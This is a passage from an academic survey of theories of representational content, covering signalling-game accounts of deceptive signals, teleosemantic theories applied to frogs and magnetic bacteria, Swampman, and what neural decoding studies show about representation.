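Shea and colleagues keep informational content and add a second kind of content. Informational content depends only on the sender's rule and the probability of each state, so it would be the same even if the receiver responded to every signal with the worst possible act. *Signals that make a Difference* (2017) raises a related objection, that Skyrms's measure captures the information that signals carry but not how that information flows through a network.

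A signal's functional content depends on which states help to keep it in use. It has such content only at an equilibrium that some selection process maintains, and only if the receiver responds differently to at least one other signal. Shea and colleagues calculate the content as follows:

1. Find each player's baseline, which is the average payoff if the receiver always performs whichever act is best for the receiver without signals.
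2. For each state, check whether both players average more than their baselines when the sender sends the signal and the receiver responds as usual.
3. If so, take the smaller of the two players' gains, averaged over the receiver's possible acts, and multiply it by the probability of the state given the signal. Otherwise, enter 0.
4. Divide each entry by the total, so that the entries add up to 1.

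Their main example is a mating game that allows deception. The sender is a male of high or low quality, and the receiver is a female who decides whether to mate. In each cell of the table, the male's payoff comes first.

| State | Mate | Don't mate |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality male | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Low-quality male | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Sending signal M1 subtracts 1/4 from a high-quality male's payoff and 1/2 from a low-quality male's, while sending M2 subtracts nothing. At the equilibrium that Shea and colleagues examine, high-quality males always send M1, and low-quality males sometimes send M1 and sometimes M2. Females accept half of the males that send M1 and reject all those that send M2.

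No player can gain by changing strategy alone. A low-quality male who sends M1 gains an average of 1.5 from the female's response and loses 0.5 by sending the signal, so he nets 1, the same as he gets from M2. A high-quality male nets 1.25 from M1, which is more than he gets from M2. Half of the males that send M1 are high-quality, so a female who mates with them averages 1, the same as she gets by refusing.

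High-quality males must make up less than half of the population, since some low-quality males send M2. Without signals, a female would therefore do best to refuse every male, and both players' baseline payoffs are 1. Both players average more than 1 when a high-quality male sends M1, but the female averages only 0.5 when a low-quality male sends it, so the low-quality state gets a 0.

| Signal | Informational content (high, low) | Functional content (high, low) |
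|---|---|---|
| M1 | ⟨0.5, 0.5⟩ | ⟨1, 0⟩, "high quality" |
| M2 | ⟨0, 1⟩, "low quality" | None |

M1 therefore means that the male is of high quality, so it is false when a low-quality male sends it. He has deceived the female if she then mates with him, but has only tried to if she refuses. M2 has no functional content because neither player ever gets more than the baseline after it, and Shea and colleagues suggest that M2 is more naturally regarded as the absence of a signal.

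The same calculation gives a strange result in another of their games, where the players have identical interests but only two signals for three equally likely states. The best they can do is use one signal for both state 1 and state 2, which leads to an act with a payoff of 7 in state 1 and 4 in state 2. Their baseline payoff is also 4, so state 2 gets a 0 in the vector and the functional content is "state 1", though the sender uses the signal equally often in both states. Half of the signal's uses are then false, even though nobody is misled or making a mistake. Shea and colleagues describe the mating game as their first case with false content, but by their definition this earlier game has false content too. If the payoff in state 2 were 4.1 instead of 4, the vector would change only from ⟨1, 0, 0⟩ to about ⟨0.97, 0.03, 0⟩, but the content would become "state 1 or state 2" and the signal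 would always be true.

Shea and colleagues also acknowledge that some versions of the Philip Sidney game have separating equilibria at which both players are worse off than they would be without signals. At these equilibria, the signals match the states perfectly but have no functional content. A different baseline might solve this problem, but they leave the question open.

Shea and colleagues also describe a game in which the same signal is sent in two states, but the sender benefits only in the first and the receiver only in the second. Each player has a functional content vector, but the combined vector is undefined. One could merge the two states into one that benefits both players. But they have no rule that would allow this merger without also turning every case of a shared signal into perfect signalling.

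### Contexts of common interest

Skyrms and Barrett's own revision takes content from contexts in which sender and receiver have the same interests. In their example, "wolf" doesn't get its meaning from the boy who cries wolf, however common false cries become. Female fireflies of the genus *Photinus* flash to attract mates, and predatory females of the genus *Photuris* copy the flash and eat the males that approach. *Photinus* males and females have a common interest in finding each other, so on this account the flash means "receptive *Photinus* female" and is false when a predator produces it. Functional content gives the same answer, because the male gains nothing by approaching a predator.

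Skyrms and Barrett think the two accounts also agree that signal 1 in their three-signal example means "state 1 or state 2". The accounts agree on this only if the receiver responds to the signal with each of the two suitable acts more than a third of the time. In the version they discuss, the receiver performs the act for state 1 99% of the time. The payoff in state 2 is then far below the baseline, so the functional content is just "state 1".

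One simulation was designed to show how lying could develop without destroying a signal's meaning. It was loosely based on tufted capuchin monkeys, which sometimes give false predator alarms to scare others away from food. The simulated players first learned an honest alarm call, and the sender could then learn when to override it. When the sender could lie safely on a quarter of the trials, it usually learned to lie only then, and the alarm kept its meaning. When opportunities to lie were much more common, the lies eventually undermined the meaning, as Godfrey-Smith's distinction between maintaining and exploitative uses would lead us to expect.

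In *Models, Information and Meaning*, Artiga asks why common interest should rule out error, since a vervet can honestly mistake a cheetah for a leopard. Skyrms and Barrett can allow for rare mistakes, because they derive content from the equilibrium that actual behaviour approximates. Frequent honest mistakes are harder for them to accommodate, because if missing a snake is fatal, a high rate of false alarms may be part of the equilibrium itself. Functional content handles such cases better. Shea and colleagues hold that a call can mean "snake" even if most calls are false alarms, as long as running for cover has been useful when there was a snake.

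The revision also doesn't cover signals that have no context of common interest. Such cases are probably unusual. Martínez and Godfrey-Smith (2015), in *Common Interest and Signaling Games*, found that the degree of common interest strongly predicts how much information senders transmit, although in rare cases senders transmitted a substantial amount with almost no common interest. The mating game also seems to be a problem for the revision, because male and female have the same interests only when the male is of high quality, and a signal can't carry information about quality when all the males are of high quality.

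Godfrey-Smith returned to the subject in *In the beginning there was information?* (2020). According to Artiga, Birch and Martínez, in *The Meaning of Biological Signals*, he criticises both Birch's proposal and the revision by Skyrms and Barrett, and argues that functional content handles deception and falsehood better.

### Who divides up the states

Every vector in these accounts depends on a list of possible states that the modeller chooses. Birch calls this choice the partition problem. If a model of vervet calls treats leopards and cheetahs as separate states, the monkeys aren't at a separating equilibrium, because they sometimes give the same call for both. If the model has a single state for large cats, they may well be at one. With coarse enough states, almost any equilibrium counts as separating, and with fine enough states, almost none does.

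Artiga divides the problem into how many states a model should have and what each stands for. Three states in a model of vervets could stand for eagles, leopards and snakes, or equally for feathers, spotted fur and scaly skin. Skyrms leaves the choice to the modeller's judgement. Artiga objects that what a vervet's call means shouldn't depend on anybody's modelling decisions, especially if the aim is to explain meaning without presupposing minds that already have thoughts. But Artiga argues that if some objective rule picks out the right states, that rule is probably already a theory of meaning, which the model only presupposes.

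One such rule would distinguish states only if their payoffs differ. Birch considers this but worries that payoffs in nature depend on such fine differences that few real populations would come close to a separating equilibrium.

Functional content, which already uses payoffs, also depends on the partition, though Artiga doesn't aim the argument at it. Suppose the frog snaps whenever its cell fires, snapping gains 3 if there is a fly and loses 1 otherwise, and the cell responds the same way to flies and pellets. In the original pond, always snapping would lose 0.2 on average, so the baseline is the payoff from never snapping, which is 0. If fly and pellet are separate states, snapping beats the baseline only when there is a fly, so the firing means "fly" and is false when a pellet causes it. But if the model has a single state for small dark things, snapping in that state gains about 1.67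 on average, because two-thirds of small dark things are flies. That is above the baseline, so the firing means "small dark thing" and is true even when a pellet causes it.

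## Content fixed by function and use

A diseased heart may be unable to pump blood, but pumping blood is still its function. Functions therefore set a standard that a thing can fail to meet, which probabilities do not. If a cell has the function of firing when a fly is near, then firing at a pellet is a failure, however often it happens. The functional content of a signal in a game relies on the same idea, because it comes from the states that help keep the signal in use.

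Teleological theories, also called teleosemantics, derive content from functions. Most define functions by history, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains. An organ's function is the effect that led natural selection to keep organs of that kind. Making a thumping noise isn't a heart's function, because the noise didn't help our ancestors survive.

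An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry shows why the definition has to mention selection. Larry Wright proposed in the 1970s that a thing's function is whatever it does that explains why it is there. Suppose a man grips an electrified pole and cannot let go because of the current. His grip lets the current through him, and the current explains why he is still gripping, so by Wright's definition the function of his grip is to let the current through. Requiring a process of selection excludes such cases. Learning can also count as selection, because reward preserves some responses and not others. Perhaps training a language model can too.

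### Dretske's recruited indicators

Dretske turned to functions in the 1986 paper "Misrepresentation" and developed the idea in his 1988 book *Explaining Behavior*. He kept his strict notion of information, which requires certainty, but now usually called it "indication". Indication can't be false, but a state can have the function of indicating something and fail to do so, as a stuck fuel gauge does. Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating.

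He saw a difficulty in the case of some marine bacteria that need to avoid oxygen. They contain tiny magnets, called magnetosomes, which line them up with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere the field slopes downward towards the north, so bacteria that follow it swim down into sediment with little oxygen. Somebody holding a bar magnet nearby can lead them up into oxygen-rich water, which kills them. This is a natural case of misrepresentation only if the magnetosomes have the function of indicating oxygen-free conditions. If their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they are working perfectly.

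Natural selection doesn't settle whether magnetosomes have the function of indicating the direction of the magnetic field or oxygen-free sediment. They indicate the sediment *by* indicating the field's direction, so selection for one was also selection for the other, which is the distality problem again. A second way of finding the sediment, such as a light sensor, wouldn't solve the problem, because a state that responded to both cues could have the function of indicating "magnetic north or dim light".

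Dretske concluded in 1986 that determinate content requires learning. If an animal can keep learning new ways to detect the same distant thing, there is no fixed list of nearer signs that its state could have the function of indicating. On this view the bacteria represent nothing determinate, and neither does a frog's cell if the frog can't learn new ways to find flies. Barry Loewer replied that the list of signs is complete once the animal dies and stops learning. Like the 1981 theory, the learning requirement seems to rule out content in senses that work from birth. Dretske later dropped it for content in general but kept it for content that explains behaviour.

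Rupert (2018), in *Representation and mental representation*, illustrates the 1988 theory with a farm. Cows trigger a state in a person's brain, and horses sometimes trigger it too, so the state indicates only "cow or horse". Sometimes the state causes the person to fetch a milking stool. This helps only when the animal is a cow, so only cows reinforce the connection between the state and fetching the stool. The state then acquires the function of indicating cows, and is false when a horse triggers it.

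This lets Dretske answer Fodor's objection about pellets that might have drifted into the pond while a young frog was learning. A pellet wouldn't have fed the frog, so it wouldn't have reinforced the connection between firing and snapping. But if everything that rewarded the frog was both a fly and food, the theory doesn't determine whether the content is "fly" or "food".

Dretske also wanted to explain how content can affect behaviour. An opera singer's high note may break a glass whatever the words mean. In the same way, a neural state triggers a movement through its physical properties alone. Dretske argued that content is a structuring cause, which explains why the state came to trigger one movement and not another. For example, the state's sensitivity to cows explains why it makes the person fetch a milking stool instead of a saddle.

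The strict definition of indication remains a problem for the later theory. Horses as well as cows triggered the state on the farm, so by that definition it never indicated cows, and indicating cows can't be why learning recruited it. If the state did indicate cows at that stage, the later theory, like the earlier one, requires learning to be free of error. Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, argued that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation with function fails, but that parts of the failure suggest how to develop a better theory.

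### Millikan's consumers

Ruth Millikan's theory, first published in 1984, relies much less on correlation. Millikan treats every representation as a message from a producer to a consumer, and holds that selection or learning has shaped the two to work together. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, it is the producer, and the nearby beavers that dive for cover are the consumers. Inside a frog, the visual system is the producer and the mechanism that shoots out the tongue is the consumer.

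Millikan's procedure for finding a representation's content has three steps:

1. Identify the effect that led selection to keep consumers of this kind.
2. Look at the past occasions on which consumers achieved that effect in the usual way.
3. Find the condition that the representation had to match on those occasions for the consumer to succeed.

Beavers that dived when they heard a tail slap benefited if there was danger and wasted energy if there wasn't. The slap therefore means that there is danger at that time and place. In a more complicated case, honeybees use the length and direction of a run in another bee's waggle dance to determine how far and in which direction to fly, so the dance represents the distance and direction of nectar.

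The frog's tongue mechanism exists because it fed the frog's ancestors, and it fed them only when there was food where they snapped. On Millikan's theory, the cell's firing therefore means "frog food here". In the original invented pond, if flies are the only food, 41% of firings are false. The theory also determines what the bacteria's magnetosomes represent, since following them helped only when it led away from oxygen. According to the lecture notes *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"*, she holds that magnetosomes direct the bacteria away from oxygen, not towards north. The bar magnet therefore does cause an error.

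On this theory, a representation only has to have matched its content often enough for its consumers to benefit, so it can be an unreliable sign of that content. Millikan even denies that a visual system could have the function of maintaining a general correlation between a type of state and red things. She points out that her own visual system can't ensure that other people's respond only to red.

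One objection is that the procedure puts too much into the content. To benefit from snapping, frogs also needed oxygen and gravity, and they needed the fly to be free of infection and no crow to be standing nearby. Defenders exclude oxygen and gravity because these are present whether or not the cell fires. Millikan answers that nothing reaching the frog's eye carries information about infection or crows, so the visual system can't have the function of signalling their absence. This seems doubtful if information is just a change in probability, because an image of a fly raises the probability of healthy food as well as the probability of food.

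Paul Pietroski objected with a story about imaginary creatures called kimu, which were colour-blind until a mutation gave some of them a brain state that occurs in response to red. They enjoy being in this state, so every morning they climb a hill to see something red, such as the rising sun. By doing so they happen to avoid the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for this reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the state means that there are no snorf here. Yet a kimu might never have seen a snorf, and would walk into a crowd of them to reach a red flag.

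Millikan accepts this result, arguing that the property a state represents need not be the property that causes it. For instance, a tortoise can represent something as food even though being nutritious is invisible. This is plausible for the tortoise, but it doesn't make what the theory implies about the red flag much easier to believe.

### Neander's sensory responses

Karen Neander's theory, set out most fully in 2017, restores the link between content and causes. Neander holds that sensory systems have response functions. A visual system may have the function of going into a certain state in response to red, if natural selection favoured it partly for doing so, and the state then represents red. Selection can favour only responses that a system can make, so the content includes only properties that can affect the system.

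For the frog, this gives the content "something small, dark and moving". Its visual system responds to those features and can't detect whether an object is nutritious or is a fly. The kimu's state means "red" for the same reason, and the frog's cell doesn't represent crows or infections.

The retinal image also triggers the frog's cell, so Neander adds a condition to exclude the image as the cell's content. Selection favoured responding to the image as a means of responding to the small dark thing, and not the reverse, so the cell represents the thing. Because this relation between means and end isn't a probability, Roche and Sober's proofs about purely probabilistic theories don't apply to it. On this theory, the cell doesn't represent food, even though responding to small dark things was a means of getting food, because the visual system doesn't respond to nutritional value. Some critics,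 including Price and Artiga, question whether the added condition is consistent with the rest of the theory.

On Neander's theory, a healthy frog that snaps at a pellet makes no perceptual error, so its failure to get a meal has to count as a failure of behaviour. In the original pond, the cell's only false firings are the 11.5% that occur when neither object is present. Neander can still point to real errors, such as those of frogs with damage to the thalamus, which try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs. She also argues that the contents she assigns suit vision science, which generally holds that visual systems represent surface features before anything deeper. This seems right for explaining how the frog's eye works.

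Neander's theory covers only sensory representations, and it isn't clear that the magnetic bacteria have any. If we apply it anyway, the content must be about a magnetic field rather than oxygen, because a lack of oxygen doesn't turn the magnets. But selection may have favoured responding to the local field as a means of responding to the Earth's. If so, the bar magnet causes an error, though not the one that Millikan's theory implies.

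A further difficulty is that a sense might always misrepresent things in the same way. Perhaps nothing is really coloured, for example, though we experience things as coloured. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, argues that theories like those of Dretske, Fodor and Millikan have trouble allowing for this. Neander's theory seems to have the same problem. If nothing is red, then on her theory no visual system can have the function of responding to red, so the state we call an experience of red must represent whatever property does cause it.

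### Shea's account of success at a task

*Representation in Cognitive Science* (Shea, 2018) asks what fixes the content of the states that cognitive scientists study, other than beliefs and conscious states. The account starts with what a system achieves, such as reaching food. This outcome must be robust, meaning that the system produces it in response to a range of inputs and in a range of conditions. If a plant closes its flowers only when the temperature changes, the outcome isn't robust, but it is minimally robust if changes in light also cause the flowers to close. Something must also explain why the system continues to produce the outcome. The explanation can be natural selection, learning, or the outcome's past contribution to the individual's survival.

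Shea calls producing such an outcome a task function. An internal state gets its content from the correlation that directly explains how the system performs its task function. Salay (2021), in *How Reductive Analyses Are Confused and How to Fix Them*, quotes Shea's summary: "Correlations turn into content when they are exploited by a system". The correlations can be weak. Shea also allows content to come from structural correspondence, in which relations among internal states match relations among things outside the system, as they might in a rat's map of its surroundings.

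Unlike Millikan, Shea doesn't need to divide a system into producers and consumers. This is an advantage for neuroscience, because brain areas connect with one another in so many ways that it is hard to identify a consumer whose output could fix content.

For the frog, the outcome to explain is catching food. The cell's correlation with food explains this directly, while its correlation with small dark things helps explain it only because such things are often food. The account therefore seems to assign the content "food" or "fly", much as Millikan's does, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that it may likewise make contents too specific. The magnetosomes' state would similarly mean "oxygen-free conditions that way", provided that the bacteria achieve their outcome robustly. If they can respond only to a magnetic field, they look rather like the plant that responds only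 to temperature.

| Account | What fixes content | Magnetic bacteria | Frog's cell | Is firing at a pellet false? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dretske (1986) | What the state has the function of indicating, given open-ended learning | Nothing determinate | Nothing determinate without such learning | No answer |
| Millikan | The condition that consumers needed in order to succeed | Oxygen-free conditions | Frog food | Yes |
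| Neander | The cause that the sensory system has the function of responding to | A magnetic field, if anything | Something small, dark and moving | No |
| Shea | The correlation that directly explains success at a task | Oxygen-free conditions, if the outcome is robust | Probably food or fly | Yes |

### The indeterminacy that remains

Fodor argued in 1990 that natural selection can't determine which of these contents is the right one. Suppose that all the flies in the frog's pond are small, dark and moving, and that nothing else in the pond is. Snapping at flies is then as useful as snapping at small, dark, moving things, and we can describe the cell's function either way.

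The usual reply is that selection depends on causes as well as correlations. Hearts that pump also thump, but only the pumping helped animals survive. This is a good answer to Fodor's argument, but it doesn't settle the content of the frog's cell. Frogs got food by responding to small dark things, so both the response and the food helped cause the cell's selection.

Neander illustrated the general problem with antelopes. A change in the shape of their haemoglobin improved their uptake of oxygen, which let them move to higher ground, where they found richer pasture, became healthier and had more offspring. Selection favoured the new shape for all of these effects, so the history of selection doesn't single out one effect as the shape's function. Neander's own theory avoids the problem for the frog by basing content only on what the visual system can respond to, and Millikan's by basing it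 on what the consumer needs.

Others have proposed different contents. Nicholas Agar combines the relevant properties into "small, dark, moving food". Manolo Martínez chooses the natural kind that explains why these properties so often occur together, which gives something like "fly". Karl Bergman, in *Should the Teleosemanticist Be Afraid of Semantic Indeterminacy?* (2021), argues that we can accept the indeterminacy because it resembles ordinary vagueness and need not spread to human beliefs. But if the cell's content is indeterminate between "food" and "small dark thing", there is no fact about whether the cell misrepresents a pellet when it fires in response to one.

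All these authors could agree about what triggers the cell, what feeds the frog and how the cell evolved, so more facts of these kinds are unlikely to end the dispute.

### A creature with no history

If content depends on history, a creature without a history has no content. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* describes the best-known example, Donald Davidson's Swampman, a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of Davidson that forms by chance after lightning strikes a swamp. Swampman would talk like Davidson, and no friend could tell them apart. But his parts have no history of selection, so on most teleological theories his brain states represent nothing. In the author's informal survey of colleagues who also hoped to explain content in natural terms, this example was the main thing that put them off teleosemantics.

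Some defenders try to explain the intuition away. In nature, anything as intricate as an eye has a history of selection, so we automatically assume that Swampman's eyes have functions too. Millikan and Neander also compare content with water. Before anybody knew that water was H₂O, people could have imagined water made of something else, though this was never possible. Similarly, we may imagine that Swampman has thoughts, but this doesn't show that he could have any.

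Papineau replies instead that teleosemantics describes only what content is in the actual world, where there is no Swampman. Peter Schulte objects that teleosemantics was meant to show that content consists in history, which is false if Swampman could have thoughts without a history.

Consciousness makes the problem harder. If Swampman has a sensation of red, then presumably it seems to him that something is red, and that already looks like content. A defender has to deny either that Swampman is conscious or that consciousness involves content.

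Another option is to define functions without history. Bence Nanay proposes, roughly, that a trait has the function of doing whatever would contribute to the organism's fitness. Swampman's eyes then have functions from the start, but critics have attacked this definition heavily.

One compromise requires only a short history. Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, argues that Swampman's states gain content once they persist for the right kind of reason. Shea's account has a similar result, because recent learning and past contributions to an individual's survival are enough for a task function. Swampman would then lack content only at first, which is much easier to accept.

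### What a state does by representing

All four accounts assign contents, but William Ramsey asked in a 2007 book what makes a state function as a representation. In a frog, light triggers a cell, which helps trigger the tongue. We can describe this as a series of causes without mentioning flies or food. Ramsey calls such states "mere causal relays" and argues that being a reliable link in a causal chain isn't enough to make something a representation, because otherwise representations would be everywhere.

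Ramsey thinks a state works more like a familiar representation if its structure matches what it stands for, as a map's does. His example is a toy car with a rudder that follows a groove, steering the wheels through an S-shaped tunnel. The groove has the same shape as the tunnel, and the car uses this match to get through. As Egan reports in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, François Tonneau objected that by this standard a key represents a lock. So matching structure doesn't clearly separate representations from other things either.

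Rupert defends states that merely detect things, and doesn't try to say what all representations have in common. He proposes three conditions for a detector to be a *mental* representation:

- It belongs to a system whose parts work together to explain intelligent behaviour.
- It helps to guide behaviour that concerns the very things that a causal or informational theory assigns as its content.
- Its role depends on distinctively cognitive processing, such as the backpropagation of error, a procedure that adjusts a neural network's connections to reduce its mistakes.

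These conditions exclude most causal relays, and probably a hard-wired reflex. The second condition also answers part of Ramsey's challenge, because it connects what a state detects with what it does. Ramsey could still object that the other two conditions describe the system around the state and don't show that the state itself does more than relay a cause.

Shea answers that contents explain how behaviour succeeds. When a rat's usual route to food is blocked and it takes a detour, the fact that some of its internal states represent places helps to explain how it reaches the food. A list of its nerve impulses doesn't show why it takes the detour. Salay objects that this compares representational explanations only with very detailed causal descriptions. Dynamical systems theory, which describes how a whole system changes over time, may explain goal-directed behaviour without mentioning either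 representations or single impulses. This doesn't refute Shea's account, but it means we can't show that representations are needed just by showing that they explain more than a list of impulses.

### Content as a gloss

Egan agrees that neuroscientists refer to real internal states when they talk of representations, but she argues that the contents they assign to those states depend partly on their own purposes. She illustrates this with an adding machine. The machine adds if we can match its physical states to numbers so that, for example, the states for 2 and 3 together cause the state for 5. The states and their causal relations are real, while the numbers are our interpretation of them.

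For Egan, the theory proper of a cognitive ability specifies the mathematical function that a mechanism computes, the structures and processes that compute it, and the reliable correlations between internal states and the environment. She argues that these are enough to explain why an organism succeeds or fails at a task. Content belongs to what she calls a gloss, which connects the theory with the ability the scientist set out to explain. The gloss can also guide research before the details are available, as when a vision scientist calls a structure an "edge" without yet knowing how the brain computes it.

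On this view, the dispute about the frog has no single right answer. A scientist who studies the frog's place in its environment may say that the cell represents a fly, while one who studies how its visual system works may say that it represents a small dark moving thing. Once the scientist chooses "fly", the cell's firing when no fly is present counts as a misrepresentation.

This fits the dispute well, but it makes the frog's errors depend on what somebody wants to explain. It also can't explain how the scientists' own thoughts get their content, since it relies on their purposes. Egan doesn't claim to offer a general theory of representation, so this is more a limit of her account than a mistake in it.

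Heemskerk (2025) argues in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience* that content sometimes belongs to the theory proper. Heemskerk accepts Egan's two requirements for this: scientists must classify states partly by their content, and something other than the scientists' purposes must determine that content. The argument relies on a 2017 study by Le Chang and Doris Tsao of face-recognition cells in macaques, which seems to meet both requirements.

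Chang and Tsao described each face with 50 numbers, 25 for its shape and 25 for its appearance apart from shape, such as skin texture. They found that a cell's response was close to a dot product, the sum of the face's numbers after each is multiplied by that cell's weight for it. Some cells had large weights mainly for shape, and others mainly for appearance. Heemskerk argues that both kinds of cell compute the same mathematical function, so Chang and Tsao must have distinguished them by their content.

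Heemskerk answers the objection that cells with different weights compute different functions by arguing that no mathematical principle determines the weights. The weights reflect which features of a face each cell responds to, and we can't explain how the cells contribute to recognising faces without mentioning those features.

This answer seems too weak. Two dot products with different weights *are* different functions, because they can give different results for the same face. Egan's theory proper also includes correlations between cells and features of the environment, so it can already distinguish shape cells from appearance cells. Heemskerk still has to show what we add by calling these features the cells' content.

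The other part of the argument is more promising. Heemskerk limits content to the information that later parts of the brain can extract from a cell's activity, which may be less than an experimenter can extract. This limit depends on the brain, not on what the scientist wants to explain. For example, a toad may be more likely to feed successfully when flies are present, but its brain may be able to extract only the presence of little black dots. If so, this limit favours Neander's answer over Millikan's. Heemskerk acknowledges that Chang and Tsao mainly showed what researchers could extract from the face cells, and that further tests are needed to show whether the macaque's brain extracts the same information.

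## What decoding from brain recordings shows

Heemskerk limits a cell's content to the information that later parts of the brain can extract from its activity. Neuroscientists more often measure the information they can extract themselves. Their simplest tool is the tuning curve, which gives a neuron's average response to each value of some feature. For example, a neuron in V1, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes, might fire 40 times a second when the animal sees a vertical line and 20 times a second when the line leans 20 degrees to either side. Its tuning curve for orientation would peak at vertical.

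An encoding model extends this idea to many features at once. Researchers often use it with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels. As *Neuroimaging-based biomarkers for pain* explains, the researcher describes each stimulus as a list of features and fits a regression that predicts a voxel's activity from those features. This gives a tuning curve for the voxel, which the researcher can test by predicting the response to new stimuli.

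Decoding goes in the other direction, from activity to stimulus. Suppose a person in a scanner looks at two striped patterns with different orientations, many times each. If the researcher records from 100 voxels, each viewing gives 100 numbers, or one point in a space with 100 dimensions. The researcher uses some of the viewings to fit a linear classifier, a flat boundary that separates most of the points for one pattern from most of the points for the other, and tests it on the rest. If it sorts the new points better than chance, the activity carries information about which pattern the person saw.

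An encoding model estimates forward probabilities, which are those of the response given the stimulus, and a decoder estimates backward probabilities, which are those of the stimulus given the response. A decoder's accuracy also sets a minimum for the mutual information between the stimulus and the recorded activity. If two stimuli are equally common and the decoder identifies each correctly 80% of the time, its guesses carry 0.28 bits about the stimulus. The activity must carry at least as much, because the decoder gets all its information about the stimulus from that activity.

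### From a response to a claim about faces

The best-known claim of this kind is that the fusiform face area represents faces. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2026) uses this claim to show how several kinds of evidence combine. The region's activity carries information about whether a face is present. Most changes in its activity go with a change in whether a face is present. It responds to faces regardless of their position or lighting. Other parts of the brain also use its activity, which researchers test by stimulating or damaging the region.

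Decoding can make it hard to tell where a representation ends. In 2001, James Haxby and colleagues left the fusiform face area out of their analysis and could still tell from activity in the surrounding cortex whether people were looking at faces. Either the representation of faces extends well beyond that area, or some of the information that researchers can decode is not part of the representation.

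### The decoder's dictum

In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) call the usual inference from such results the decoder's dictum. The dictum is that if researchers can decode information from patterns of neural activity, they have strong evidence that the patterns represent that information. Ritchie and colleagues find it in both experimental papers and reviews, and argue that it is false.

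A reasonable argument supports the dictum. If the brain encodes information in patterns of activity and uses it later, the patterns must be decodable. To a first approximation, a neuron that receives such a pattern takes a weighted sum of its inputs, as a linear classifier does. So if a linear classifier can distinguish faces from houses from such a pattern, a neuron at the next stage could too.

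Researchers distrust more powerful decoders because they can extract information that a brain area carries but may not represent. For example, the signals leaving the retina contain all the visual information the brain will get about whether something is a face. A complex enough decoder could therefore detect faces from these signals, but few neuroscientists would say that the retina represents faces.

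Ritchie and colleagues reply that linear classifiers are also "informationally greedy". A classifier will use any difference that helps it separate the conditions, whether or not the brain uses that difference. The researcher usually doesn't know which difference the classifier used.

Their main example is V1, where the facts about single neurons are well established. Neurons there respond to the orientation of lines, and those with similar tuning sit together in narrow columns. Linear classifiers can decode orientation from fMRI scans of V1, but it is unclear why this works, because a typical voxel is too large to pick out individual columns. Each voxel might contain slightly more columns tuned to one orientation than to another, which the decoder could use. The decoder might instead use a large-scale bias in the way V1 maps the visual field, or activity produced by the edges of the stimulus.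 So even where the brain does represent what the researcher decodes, the decoder may be relying on something else.

Decoding can also rank areas in the wrong order. Most neurons in the visual area V5, also called MT, respond to the direction of motion, compared with fewer than half in V1. Yet in 2009, Seymour and colleagues decoded motion from fMRI scans with 86% accuracy in V1 and only 65% in V5.

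A failure to decode information does not show that it is missing. Recordings from single neurons in a macaque's anterior face patches show that the cells strongly distinguish one individual's face from another's, but Dubois and colleagues could not decode facial identity from fMRI scans of the same areas.

These cases show that the dictum doesn't hold in general. A successful decoder still shows that the activity differs systematically between the conditions, but it doesn't show what the difference consists of or whether anything in the brain responds to it.

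### Binary numbers from decimal digits

Encoding models predict brain responses from features the researcher chooses, such as colour, sound and movement. Popov, Ostarek and Tenison (2018), in *Practices and pitfalls in inferring neural representations*, argue that even if such a model predicts a region's response to new words, the region may not represent words in terms of those features, because a model can also succeed when the brain uses different features that correlate with the chosen ones.

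A simulation with numbers illustrates the problem. Each whole number from 0 to 99,999 stood for a stimulus, and its 17 binary digits stood for the activity of 17 voxels. The encoding model described each number by its five decimal digits. The researchers fitted a linear regression to 90% of the numbers and used it to predict the binary patterns of the rest. They then ranked all the real test patterns by their similarity to each prediction. On average, the correct pattern ranked above about 70% of the others, compared with 50% by chance.

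The "voxels" contain no decimal digits, but the model works because binary and decimal represent the same quantities. The first binary digit is 1 for every number from 65,536 upwards, so it must be 1 if the first decimal digit is 7, 8 or 9, and 0 if the first decimal digit is 0 to 5. The last binary digit depends only on whether the number is odd, which a weighted sum of decimal digits hardly predicts. The model therefore does well on some voxels and badly on others. A researcher who knew only that its predictions were better than chance could wrongly conclude that the region uses a decimal code.

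### Linking patterns to behaviour

A better test is whether the decodable information also predicts what people do. In 2007, Mark Williams and colleagues scanned people who were judging shapes. They could decode a shape's category from both early visual areas and the lateral occipital complex, a higher visual area. But the decoding differed between correct and incorrect answers only in the higher area, which suggests that people relied on the information there to answer.

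Ritchie and colleagues think such predictions are still not enough. An area can carry information that correlates with what the brain uses, but in a format that later areas can't read directly. They propose testing whether the structure of the neural patterns predicts behaviour in the way expected from a psychological model of how people make the decision.

*Neural Decoding and “Inner” Psychophysics* (2016), by J. Brendan Ritchie and Thomas Carlson, sets out one version of this proposal, which uses the distance between a pattern and the classifier's boundary. In standard models of decision-making, evidence close to the boundary between two answers is ambiguous, so people take longer to respond. If the brain's boundary resembles the classifier's, people should respond faster to objects whose patterns lie further from it.

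Grootswagers, Cichy and Carlson (2018), in *Finding decodable information that can be read out in behaviour*, tested this prediction across the brain. They used fMRI scans from two experiments, each with 15 people, who viewed 92 objects in one and 118 in the other while doing an unrelated task. For each distinction, such as animate or inanimate, 50 other people sorted the same pictures online as fast as they could. The researchers trained a classifier on the small cluster of voxels around each point in the brain. They checked whether it could decode the category, and whether an object's distance from the classifier's boundary predicted how quickly people sorted it.

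| Distinction | Voxels where the category was decodable | Voxels where distance predicted reaction time |
|---|---|---|
| Animate or inanimate, first experiment | 11,745 | 6,410 for animate, none for inanimate |
| Animate or inanimate, second experiment | 8,824 | 2,015 for animate, none for inanimate |
| Face or body | 10,661 | 226 for faces, none for bodies |
| Human or animal | 4,863 | None |
| Food or not food | 1,092 | None for food, 154 for not food |

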